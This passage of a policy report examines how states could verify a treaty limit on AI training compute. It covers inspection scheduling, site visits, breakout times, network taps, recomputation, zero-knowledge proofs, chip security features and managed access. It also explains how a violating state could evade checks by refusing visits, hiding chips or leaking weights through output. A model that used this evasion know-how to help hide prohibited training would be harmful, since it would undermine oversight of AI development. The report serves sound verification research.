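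The states can fix most of this by having only the inspecting state seal its number, after which the inspected state sends its own openly. The inspecting state can then work out the site, but the inspected state can't until the team lands and reveals the sealed number, which proves that the site came from the draw. Neither side can steer the result, because the inspecting state fixed its number first and the inspected state chose without seeing it. An inspecting state that disliked the site could refuse to reveal its number, but it would then lose the visit. The states could draw fresh numbers every week and use them to decide whether a visit takes place as well as where. If the inspecting state also reveals its number after weeks without a visit, the inspected state can check that it has kept to the published odds.

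### What happens on a routine visit

No state has admitted foreign inspectors to a data centre to check a training limit, so the steps below combine nuclear practice with proposals for AI. These steps would need detailed rules. The official analysis of New START, in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), has about 190 pages. About 80 of them cover inspections, with separate parts on transport, site diagrams, unique identifiers and the inspectors' equipment.

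New START required at least 32 hours' notice before an inspection team reached the country, and the team named the base it would visit only after landing. The host then had to take the inspectors there within a fixed time. At a data centre, the host could remove chips before inspectors arrive, and the training limit affects how easily it could do so. The roughly 320 chips needed to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days fit into 40 servers, which a single truck could remove overnight. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need about 32,000 chips, which fill 4,000 servers and would be much harder to remove before an inspection.

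As soon as the inspectors name a site, its staff must not remove chips or erase logs. Cameras at the loading doors should show whether any chips left. The host can let customers' work continue, since the logs will still show a forbidden job that stops at this point.

On arrival, the inspectors open the site's sealed declaration and compare it with what they see. A site with 10,000 chips, at eight per server, has 1,250 servers. The inspectors count the servers, then open a few at random to read serial numbers and confirm that the chips work.

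Inspectors also look for undeclared equipment, partly by checking how much power the site uses. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 declared chips need about 14 megawatts. If the site draws 20 megawatts, the extra 6 could supply about 4,300 undeclared chips. Inspectors have to trace the power supply themselves, because a generator behind the building would not show up on the utility's meter.

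Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the data that chips exchange in training. Visiting inspectors could then check the cables to make sure nobody had joined two groups together.

Inspectors can also use visits to interview staff. Wasil and colleagues worry that a determined state would stop potential whistleblowers from contacting inspectors, and they suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors choose interviewees at random, being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as an informer.

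Before leaving, the inspectors put numbered seals on doors, racks and recorders and check any cameras. The next team can then start by checking the seals and focus on whatever has changed. Scher and Thiergart think the main purpose of such visits is to make sure declared chips stay where they are, and that counting and camera monitoring could begin immediately.

### What earlier limits on visits protected

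New START let each side make up to 18 inspection visits a year. According to Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), up to ten could be to bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and up to eight to places such as storage, repair and test sites. The older START I treaty had allowed 28 visits, but New START gave the United States more visits per site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the 18 visits had to cover only 35 Russian sites, while the 28 had covered 70 sites in four countries.

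That is 0.51 visits per site instead of 0.40. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed "almost twice as many" inspections per facility. His figure is correct only if each of the ten visits to an operating base counts as two because inspectors could now do two jobs in one trip. For an AI agreement, too, negotiators can tell little from the number of visits until they know how many sites there are and what a team may do at each.

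The limits did more than save money:

| New START rule | What it protected | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 18 visits a year | Working bases from constant disruption | An agreed weekly chance of a visit |
| One missile opened per visit to a base | The other missiles from close examination | A few servers opened per visit |
| Covers over the warheads | Everything about them except their number | Covers over equipment |
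| No visits to silos for missile interceptors | American missile defences | Exempt military sites |

The last rule shows how to make an exemption safe. The Congressional Research Service explains that the treaty banned both sides from converting interceptor silos to hold long-range missiles, or missile silos to hold interceptors. Inspectors therefore had no reason to look inside the interceptor silos. An exempt AI site would need a similar safeguard in the form of a physical barrier to forbidden training runs, such as the cap on its chips discussed earlier.

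Nuclear safeguards offer closer models for random visits. At some factories that make reactor fuel, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly files declarations in an electronic "mailbox" before knowing whether inspectors will come, and keeps the declared material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then arrive at random and compare the material with the declarations. Because they might check any declaration, a handful of visits can cover a whole year's production, and the plant avoids having inspectors there all the time. Daily hashes of a data centre's logs would work in much the same way.

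At commercial plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges, operators must let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of an unannounced request. The delay, together with limits on how often inspectors come and where they walk, protects the design of the machines. Two hours is long enough to cover a sensitive part, but too short to restore pipework that has been rearranged to make weapon-grade uranium. Notice for a data centre should follow the same principle. An operator can clear its screens in minutes, but it can also stop a training job in seconds, so even with very short notice, only the hardware and the log will remain for inspectors to examine.

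### How fast a prohibited run could finish

The IAEA bases its inspection timetable on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. The goal is three months for material in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Diplomats use a related measure called breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

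A training limit also implies a deadline. The table covers the state with 20 data centres and 18 visits a year. It assumes that the violator uses one site with 10,000 chips, and it leaves out any surviving logs.

| Training limit | Time the site needs to reach it | Chance that a visit coincides | Visits a year for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 52% | 18 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 7% | 175 |
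| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 1% | about 1,750 |

With 100,000 chips at a site, each duration in the table would move down one row, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days. No realistic number of visits would interrupt a run at the limit MIRI proposes.

Missing the deadline is also worse for AI than for uranium. A state that has enriched enough uranium for a bomb still has to build the weapon, and others can try to seize or destroy the uranium. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The violator can copy it to a small drive on the day training ends, and no inspector could later prove that every copy was gone. Even an interrupted run may leave the violator with a useful intermediate version of the model.

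Negotiators can give inspectors some more time by requiring states to declare a run well before it reaches the limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and every run above 10^25 must be declared, an undeclared run becomes a violation at a tenth of the limit. Inspectors at the 10,000-chip site would then have about 260 days to find it before it reached the limit. With a limit of 10^24 and a declaration threshold of 10^23, they would have less than three days.

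Detecting a violation months after the training run still has some value, because the violator can lose the deal's future benefits. If cheating would bring only a modest advantage, a 60 per cent chance of exposure within a year may be enough to deter it. But if a lead in AI is close to decisive, the complying state needs to know while it can still catch up.

### Visits or permanent monitors

If equipment monitors a site continuously, a violator gains nothing by guessing when inspectors will come, and the equipment can raise an alarm within hours. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs to appear before a violator gains any meaningful advantage. Under a low limit, only continuous monitoring could provide such early warning.

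It also puts a rival's device permanently inside the building, and a live feed from it would carry the risks of exposure that Daley describes. States have backed away from permanent monitoring before. New START had no equivalent of the INF Treaty's constant watch at the Soviet factory gate and relied instead on notice. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia had to report a new solid-fuelled missile 48 hours before it left the plant and again when it arrived, which made the missile easier to follow by satellite. This worked because satellites can see something as large as a missile, but they can't follow a training job.

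A reasonable compromise is a recorder that runs continuously but keeps its data on site. Inspectors open random stretches of the record when they visit, so the rival sees very little of it. But they can find evidence only at the next visit, which is too late for a three-day training run. The device could also send a signal confirming only that its seals are intact and that the site's power use is within the declared range. Inspectors would still have to visit, because a camera may be replaying old footage.

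For a limit around 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could probably rely mostly on random visits and surviving logs. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require permanent monitors at nearly every large site, and inspectors would visit mainly to check the monitors.

### Signs that the system is failing

Edward Warner, who represented the Defense Secretary in the New START talks, told senators that inspections would deter cheating because each side would know the other could uncover discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. This deterrent depends on inspectors gaining access to the sites.

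Allowing even one refusal a year can sharply reduce the chance of detecting a violation. In the example with 20 sites and surviving logs, suppose the host could turn away one visit a year without consequences, perhaps by blaming a fire alarm or a storm. A violator would save the refusal for the site where it broke the limit. Inspectors would then have to draw that site twice, and the chance of detection would fall from 60 to 23 per cent. Inspectors should therefore make a postponed visit to the same site as soon as the obstacle has gone, with the freeze on chips and logs in force throughout the delay.

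A single delay is hard to judge because it may have an innocent cause, such as a cancelled flight. Inspectors can look for patterns by recording the time between naming a site and entering it on every visit. If most sites admit them within ten hours and one regularly takes thirty, they should ask why, regardless of the reason given for each delay.

Where the agreement sets a fixed yearly quota of inspections, both sides should watch how quickly it is used. If the inspecting state has used most of its visits by summer, the host knows it can cheat later in the year with less risk of being caught. The host may even have prompted the early visits by producing odd but harmless readings in the spring.

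Patterns in the site selections are the least reliable sign of a rigged draw. With 18 visits a year to 20 sites, any given site has a 40 per cent chance of going a whole year without one. Over three years, slightly more than one of the 20 sites will, on average, go unvisited by chance. A government that noticed this might suspect rigging, while one that had rigged the draw could blame chance. It would take many years of statistics to resolve the dispute, but either state can check the draw on the day of the visit using two revealed numbers and a hash.

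## Checking what chips computed without seeing it

Inspectors test a randomly selected stretch of a data centre's records. They have to find out whether the chips did what the records describe, without reading the code, data or model. Researchers have proposed retraining small parts of a run, fingerprinting the traffic on a site's cables, using cryptographic proofs, and relying on security features inside the chips. Some of these methods work well for checking declared runs but are little help in detecting undeclared work on the same chips.

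### Retraining short stretches of a run

Training is nearly repeatable because, as Shavit points out, the finished model depends almost entirely on the settings, the order of the data and the random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). Anyone who has all of these can repeat part of the training and check whether they get the same result.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) used this to let developers show that a model was theirs, since only the real trainer would have its full history. Shavit adapted the idea for inspections:

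1. During training, the operator saves a snapshot of the model every so many steps, along with the settings and the exact data used in between. Together these form the training transcript, and the operator gives the inspecting state a commitment to it.
2. Inspectors choose some of the stretches between snapshots.
3. Somebody loads the snapshot at the start of a stretch, feeds in the recorded data in the recorded order, and trains up to the next snapshot.
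4. Inspectors compare the result with the snapshot in the transcript.

Inspectors can then match the fingerprints in Shavit's chip logs to these transcripts. Each transcript must start from random values, because one that started from a half-trained model would leave out the computation already used to train it.

Saving snapshots more often reduces the computation needed to check a run but increases the storage. Suppose an operator uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion parameters and saves 1,000 snapshots. Each snapshot takes up about 1.6 terabytes, because resuming training exactly requires several stored numbers per parameter, so the transcript fills 1.6 petabytes. Each stretch between snapshots contains 10^21 FLOP, which a hundred H100-class chips can repeat in about seven hours. Testing 59 stretches, the sample worked out earlier for a transcript that is 5 per cent false,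 takes about 6 per cent of the computation used in the original run. With 10,000 snapshots, the same number of tests takes 0.6 per cent, but the transcript grows to 16 petabytes.

The comparison in step 4 rarely gives an exact match, because chips round the result of each operation and may add numbers in a different order each time. If a computer keeps four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1,000 when it adds from left to right, but 1,001 when it adds the two small numbers first. Inspectors must therefore accept any result within a set distance of the recorded snapshot. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that this distance must exceed ordinary rounding noise but stay far below the gap between separate runs of the same training.

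Such a tolerance leaves room for false records, and Shavit notes that later papers defeated the original check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several tests that together catch every attack published up to then. One checks whether the model fits the data it has supposedly just trained on better than data from elsewhere in the run. Another checks whether the model changed about as much as it did in neighbouring stretches of the run. Inspectors repeat the training for any stretch that looks odd, plus some random stretches for comparison. These tests improve on the original check, but they may miss new attacks.

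Making training exactly repeatable would be a sturdier fix, because a falsified stretch would then have to match the rerun in every digit. Operators can do this by forcing chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows training somewhat. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the slowdown on eight H100s training a 7-billion-parameter model. Each training step took 1.6 per cent longer with passages of about 2,000 tokens, and 8.2 per cent longer with passages four times as long.

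Transcripts were designed to expose people who claim work they never did, but a state that breaks a training limit would be hiding work it did. Even a perfect transcript of one run doesn't show what else the chips were doing. Compute accounting, which leaves few chip-hours unexplained, can solve this problem, but it gives the operator a reason to exaggerate the size of its declared runs. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors may need to check how much computation a declared job used, as well as whether its results are right.

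Somebody also has to do the retraining. Shavit assumes that the operator will not reveal its data, weights or settings, so inspectors must run the check without direct access to them. They need a place where a rival's computers can process secret data without leaking it.

### Fingerprinting what goes through the cables

The results of a hidden training run are of little use until they leave the chips. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds on this by combining network taps with recomputation in a sealed room at the data centre. It is a working draft from MIRI that openly invites criticism. One design for the tap comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The whole system would work like this:

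1. The two states agree on a group of chips and isolate it, so that data can enter and leave only through tapped cables.
2. The tap hashes the data going through and sends the inspecting state nothing but the hashes. A glass splitter on that line gives the inspected state a copy of the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else went out.
3. The inspected state keeps the data itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
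4. Days or months later, the inspecting state names some hashes at random.
5. The inspected state feeds the matching data into the sealed room. The room holds at least three small, separate clusters of computers: each state supplies one that it trusts, and a third party supplies another.
6. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

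The inspecting state learns the hashes, the verdict and any labels the inspected state chose to attach, such as "file download". The confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Cankaya adds that inspectors can recheck old records with better software, so a violator would have to anticipate future programs.

Repeating a large computation takes fast AI chips, which at least one of the states will distrust. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted machine gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the recorded result, so even a tampered chip can match that result only by doing the computation.

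#### How predictable output limits hidden traffic

Ordinary output could still carry hidden information. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one using random numbers. An operator who could choose freely among 150,000 tokens could hide about 17 bits in each choice. But if the operator must record the random seed, nearly every token can be predicted by recomputing the output, which makes unexpected tokens easy to spot.

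*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning workshop, bases an inspection system on how well a permitted computation predicts each token of output. The better the prediction, the less capacity the output has to secretly carry the results of an undeclared job. If recomputation settles nine tokens in ten and leaves two equally likely candidates for the tenth, the output can hide one bit in every ten tokens.

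In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how recomputation can limit the theft of models through their output. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the paper's results for a 30-billion-parameter model imply that an operator subject to these checks could hide at most roughly 0.1 bits per token, less than 0.5% of what an unchecked operator could hide.

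Even 0.1 bits per token is too much for the biggest sites. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days or a 200-gigabyte model in about 11 hours. The estimate assumes that every chip is busy and that the violator controls all the output.

Exact recomputation would bring the figure close to zero. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the apparently random differences come from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce. According to Cankaya, the operator would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divided up the work, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last changes while a model is running. His demonstration used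 a model with 4 billion parameters and software not optimised for speed, so the computing overhead at a frontier data centre is still unclear.

#### What it would cost, and what might get past it

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has measured the actual cost or installation time. The parts are familiar, and the Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 devices to tap and record its trading network. But the tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose still needs testing in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers' equipment has performed part of the job at that speed.

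The design is further along for inference than for training, which is a serious gap because a training limit depends on catching large training runs. A group of chips that serves customers can be as small as a few hundred, with mostly text going in and out. For training, the isolated group may have to include the entire cluster. Otherwise the taps must cover the links between chips, which carry so much data that inspectors could probably only sample it. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is testing whether simple glass splitters work at those speeds.

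All of this also depends on the seal around the chips. Inspectors have to block or monitor every other way data could leave, including radio signals and power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden transmissions below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. That may be enough around the chips, because a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50 years to leak at one kilobit a second. The sealed room needs stricter protection because the inspecting state's own machines handle the secrets there, and even a few bits leaked per check could add up.

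Taps cannot show that the chips inside were otherwise idle. Inspectors could test this by filling the chips' memory with random data and then requesting pieces of it at very short notice. A chip that returns them in time has no room left for another model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes, so the test would suit occasional checks. He believes nobody has yet demonstrated a way to distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's by response time.

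### Proving the arithmetic

With zero-knowledge proofs, the inspecting state's machines would never handle the data. The inspected state runs a program that produces a short file, and the inspecting state uses another program to accept or reject it. An accepted file shows that the operator has secret inputs that produce the committed result when put through the agreed computation, and it reveals nothing else about those inputs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, the checker sees fingerprints of the data, the rules, and the model before and after training, and learns whether the operator kept to the rules and budgets.

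Such proofs are possible because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, with a thousand rows and columns each takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed answer C, an inspector can pick a random list of a thousand numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. But the test needs exact arithmetic, and chips round as they go, so the two sides differ slightly even when the operator is honest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that earlier systems avoided this problem by converting the model to a form of exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips had performed.

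#### Why earlier researchers thought it impractical

*zkDL* (2023) presented what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for networks far smaller than today's language models. Later systems took about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step, and just over 13 minutes to prove one inference pass, for models with 13 billion parameters. A frontier training run takes many thousands of steps on a much larger model.

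Shavit concluded in 2023 that cryptographic proofs could not efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of parameters. Baker and colleagues later estimated that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, proving a month's work by a thousand chips within another month would occupy 500 million chips. Baker and colleagues also expected the proof to reveal the model's design. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) similarly states that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the public part of the proof contains it.

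#### The case for trying

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think both problems are specific to the older systems and can be avoided. In their scheme, before the run begins, the operator commits to a private description of the training procedure, the starting weights and the data. Inspectors pick some of the data at random, and the operator proves that it carried out one complete training step on it as described. During the run, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers.

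Inspectors can then challenge any step. The operator repeats the relevant work and proves that 4,605 randomly selected numbers for each result under test match the commitments and were computed correctly. If one number in a hundred is wrong, the chance of missing the error is about 1 in 10^20. Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP, and the operator cannot produce a valid proof once that total exceeds its declared maximum, which is very close to what a training limit requires. The inspecting state would see the declared maximum, the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but not its design, weights or data.

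Nearly all of the reduction in work comes from sampling. For a model with 405 billion parameters, proving every operation in one step would take about a hundred thousand times as much work as proving the sample. The new estimate doesn't contradict the one by Baker and colleagues, who estimated the work needed to prove the whole computation, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the work needed for a spot check. The spot check also needs the taps, because without an independent record of the traffic an operator could commit to made-up results that agree with one another. Somebody would therefore still have to guard the cables, although the scheme would remove the need for the sealed room.

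Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a $100 million training run would add $2–10 million to its cost, mostly for making the arithmetic repeatable. A broad set of proofs would add about $326,000, and checks aimed only at a compute limit would add perhaps $15,000–25,000. They describe the overhead as single-digit, although the top of their range is about 10 per cent. The overhead also rises with the length of the training passages, and the estimate relies on measurements from eight chips. Single-digit overhead is plausible for now, but far from established at frontier scale.

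Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029 if counted from June 2026. That depends on solving thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving, using the chips' own arithmetic, that the backward half of training was done correctly. In this half, the program works out the corrections to each parameter. Nobody has done such a proof for a full language model. The researchers would count doing it for a model with a million parameters as a success, and they say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Other open problems include matching the bytes on a cable to the numbers inside the training run, and telling random hardware faults from tampering.

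The scheme also leaves out reinforcement learning, training spread over several sites, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are of the last type. An agreement between the United States and China could hardly rely on a check that did not cover them, so extending the scheme matters as much as the original design.

By November 2026, researchers were still working up from smaller tasks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model the natural starting point. It reports that researchers can now combine the proofs of single steps into one certificate for a whole run. It also describes a proof that takes less computation and shows that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation needed for that proof does not grow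 with the number of training steps, but for the same reason inspectors cannot use it to determine how much computation went into the model.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be useful sooner for confirming that chips were doing inference. Cankaya gives a figure of 803 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a hundred chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If those covered a random sample of declared jobs and all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three declared jobs in 10,000 were false. Cankaya's plan B is to replace the sealed room with these proofs if they come to require little enough computation.

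### Security features inside the chip

Many modern processors and some AI chips offer confidential computing. The chip hashes the software it loads, signs the hash with a secret key that its maker controls, and encrypts the data it works on. An inspector anywhere can check the signature to learn which program and model the chip loaded, without learning anything about the data. For a training limit, the approved program would also have to count FLOP and report the total.

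Where chips already support it, confidential computing is the least disruptive of the methods, and it needs no sealed room. Participants discussed its limits in May 2026 at a workshop on verifying AI development, organised by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that confidential computing requires trust in the company that designs the chip and manages its keys, and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It is also generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

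Both states would have to trust the chips. If a Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips, American inspectors would have to believe that Chinese engineers, with years of physical access, had not opened them and extracted the keys. China would need to be confident that Nvidia, which is subject to American law, had not built in a way to read Chinese data. If a Chinese company made the chips instead, the inspectors would be relying on signatures that the company, and perhaps its government, could produce at will.

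New chips designed for verification might resolve some of these doubts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install them.

### Slow links between chips

A much coarser approach, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to put slow links between groups of 128 chips. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, a group sends out some 8 megabits a second, which fits through a link of 10 megabits a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters jointly with other groups in the usual way would require the group to exchange about 200 gigabytes of corrections after every step. Each exchange would take nearly two days over that link, while ordinary training repeats it every few seconds or minutes. For the group's output to fit, the operator would have to strip out the formatting that usually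 surrounds each token, which can take up fifty times as much space as the text.

The inspecting state learns almost nothing from this check except how the chips are connected. But the interconnect limit does not restrict what a single group of chips can do. At H100 speeds, 128 chips can perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, and 10^26 FLOP in 62 years. Groups of this size are safe under a training limit of 10^26 FLOP but too large under the 10^24 limit that MIRI prefers. Training methods that need less communication between chips, which MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* discusses, weaken the check further.

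Developers have some experience with a related measure. According to the same MIRI document, Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth to help protect its model weights from theft.

Power readings are also coarse. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint from November 2026, derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation a given record of power use allows. This addresses the case in which an operator is trying to hide work, which the preprint describes as an open question. Researchers at the May workshop thought the coarseness of such measurements could be an advantage between states, because less detailed measurements of a data centre reveal fewer commercial secrets.

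### Does a regime need hardware that both sides trust?

| Method | What the inspecting state learns | Cost | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining stretches of a run | Pass or fail, if done in a sealed room | 0.6–6% of the run in the example, plus storage | Published methods; early checks defeated | Says nothing about undeclared runs |
| Taps and a sealed room | Hashes, optional job labels and a verdict | Goal of under 10% of the hardware's cost | Design; tap still needs hardware tests | Depends on the seal, and training traffic is hard to tap |
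| Zero-knowledge proofs | Declared maximum FLOP, number of layers, rough size | Estimated at 2–10% of the run | Proof of concept perhaps in 2029 | No proof yet of full training; still needs taps |
| Security features in chips | Which software and model a chip loaded | Low on existing chips; 6–10 years for new ones | In use, but unsuited to the largest models | Trust in the maker, and physical attacks |
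| Slow links between chips | How the chips are connected | Rules out joint work by large groups | Proposal; related limits in use against theft | Training that needs less communication |

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building processors that two rival states could both trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers planted a flaw by changing only the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon. The layout was unchanged, and even an electron microscope would have had trouble finding the flaw. Arms control specialists have tried for three decades to develop shared electronics for nuclear inspections but, in his account, have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya and colleagues add that nobody can patch such a flaw once the chip is in use.

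In his system, the two states need to agree only on parts that contain no logic. The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres that an inspector can examine under a microscope. Each state runs everything else on separate machines that it trusts, and the two states compare the results.

The best argument for putting security inside the chip is that traffic on a cable is only indirect evidence of what the chip did. The taps in the zero-knowledge scheme do not cover links between chips in the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this gap as an open problem and suggest investigating secure hardware in the chip itself as a solution. They would also let early users rely on network cards that sign their own records, although they consider this weaker against a well-resourced state. Under a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would also have to cover many small sites. Trustworthy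 chips could report from all of them, while a guarded room with three sets of computers at each site would be far too expensive.

Cankaya's approach doesn't fully avoid the supply problem either, because each state still needs some computers that it trusts. He acknowledges that securing the supply of certain components, even for one government, takes years and expensive infrastructure. The United States and China could probably manage this, because the most sensitive devices in his design are small and simple.

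Trusted chips would make a training limit easier to check, but an agreement that waited for them could not begin for most of a decade. The workshop report also concludes that signed reports from hardware inside an adversary's data centre would probably not be enough on their own. Taps and duplicate checking are therefore the better option for the next few years, provided they withstand a determined attack. Cankaya and colleagues think a small demonstration would need only one AI server, one tap and one server for the checks, and that a few engineers could develop the device within months.

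## Limiting what inspectors and reports reveal

Even when inspectors can check a computation without seeing it, they still walk through the building, and their government receives regular reports. Anything a rival learns from these visits and reports, beyond whether the other state kept the limit, is leakage. Every check causes some leakage, so negotiators have to decide which secrets most need protection.

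### What a rival could learn

A training limit changes the value of some secrets. Today a developer would probably worry most about its model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the result of a whole training run. Under a limit, stealing a new model would give a rival no more than it could get from a training run it is allowed to do itself. But some models trained before the agreement used more computation than the limit allows, so a rival that stole one would gain a model it could not reproduce under the agreement.

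Training methods become more valuable under a limit. If both states must stop at 10^24 FLOP, the state with the more efficient method gets the better model. A method that needs only a third of the computation is worth as much to its owner as a limit three times higher. An engineer may be able to explain such a method in a few sentences.

Spare capacity means chips that are idle or doing work that could wait. A rival that knew a state's spare capacity could estimate how fast that state would start a race if the agreement collapsed. Site vulnerabilities include the substation, the cooling plant and the places where cables enter the building, which a saboteur could attack without going near a chip.

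Nobody has measured these harms, so any ranking is a judgement. The ranking below puts military work first because exposing it could show a rival what a state's intelligence services know and how its forces plan to fight.

| Secret | Harm (1 = worst) | Difficulty of protecting it (1 = hardest) | Reason for the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military workloads | 1 | 4 | A state can move them to separate buildings |
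| Training methods | 2 | 3 | They are short, and staff know them by heart |
| Model weights | 3 | 6 | The files are huge, and inspectors never need a copy |
| Site vulnerabilities | 4 | 2 | Visitors see much of the site |
| Spare capacity | 5 | 1 | Inspectors have to account for chip time |
| Customer data | 6 | 5 | Inspectors don't need it, and operators can encrypt it |

The two secrets that are hardest to keep are not the most harmful to reveal. Spare capacity is almost impossible to hide from a rival that checks how a state uses its chips, so a state that can't accept revealing it probably shouldn't sign. Training methods are the most difficult case because they are both hard to hide and harmful to reveal.

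### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 addresses a similar problem. Inspectors may need to enter a plant that makes pesticides or medicines, whose owners have trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The host can restrict what inspectors see if it answers their concerns in another way, an arrangement called managed access. The convention's Verification Annex sets out the rules for managed access in inspections that one member demands of another.

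The host may remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off computers. It may allow samples to be tested only for the chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. It could lift part of a cover, for example, or let them look into a room from the doorway. It may not limit access to hide a violation.

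Inspectors and hosts negotiate the details at the site. If they can't agree, the inspectors can't force entry, but their report describes how much access and cooperation they received, so a host that covers too much risks a damaging report. The convention's 41-member Executive Council then considers whether a violation took place. These rules have had little real testing, since no member formally demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

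Two rivals would have no such council, and the inspectors would come from the rival state. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, which both sides quietly accepted. She also mentions the worry that a visitor to a naval base might carry away useful dust on his shoes. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, which covers 99 verification arrangements from 1959 to 2015, finds that international bodies tend to get access to wider areas, while inspectors from a rival state concentrate on particular items. The narrower approach would suit a data centre, where inspectors need to examine servers of their choice but don't need to wander around.

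Uppsala University (2026), which proposes an AI treaty organisation, still counts working out the access rules among the tasks ahead. Negotiators could avoid many arguments at the door by agreeing in advance on what the host must offer in exchange for each restriction:

| The host may | It must then |
|---|---|
| Switch off screens and cover customers' names | Show the serial number of any server that inspectors pick |
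| Keep some racks closed | Let inspectors measure and cap the power that reaches them |
| Withhold logs and code | Run the agreed checks on them in a sealed room |
| Screen off power and cooling equipment | Let inspectors meter every supply line |
| Fix the route and supply clothing and cameras | Take inspectors to every server they select |

These substitutes work better when the limit on training compute is high. Suppose an operator keeps 100 racks closed because they hold customers' data, and inspectors cap the power to each at 5 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the operator could hide about 357 AI chips in the racks. Those chips would need about 22 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only 81 days to perform 10^24. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to look inside the racks or insist on a much lower power cap.

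#### Separate buildings

Covers protect military work poorly when it runs on chips that also serve civilians. An inspector who tests a random stretch of such a site's records may select records of an intelligence agency's work. Either the agency would have to trust the sealed room completely, or the operator would have to refuse the test, which would look like cheating.

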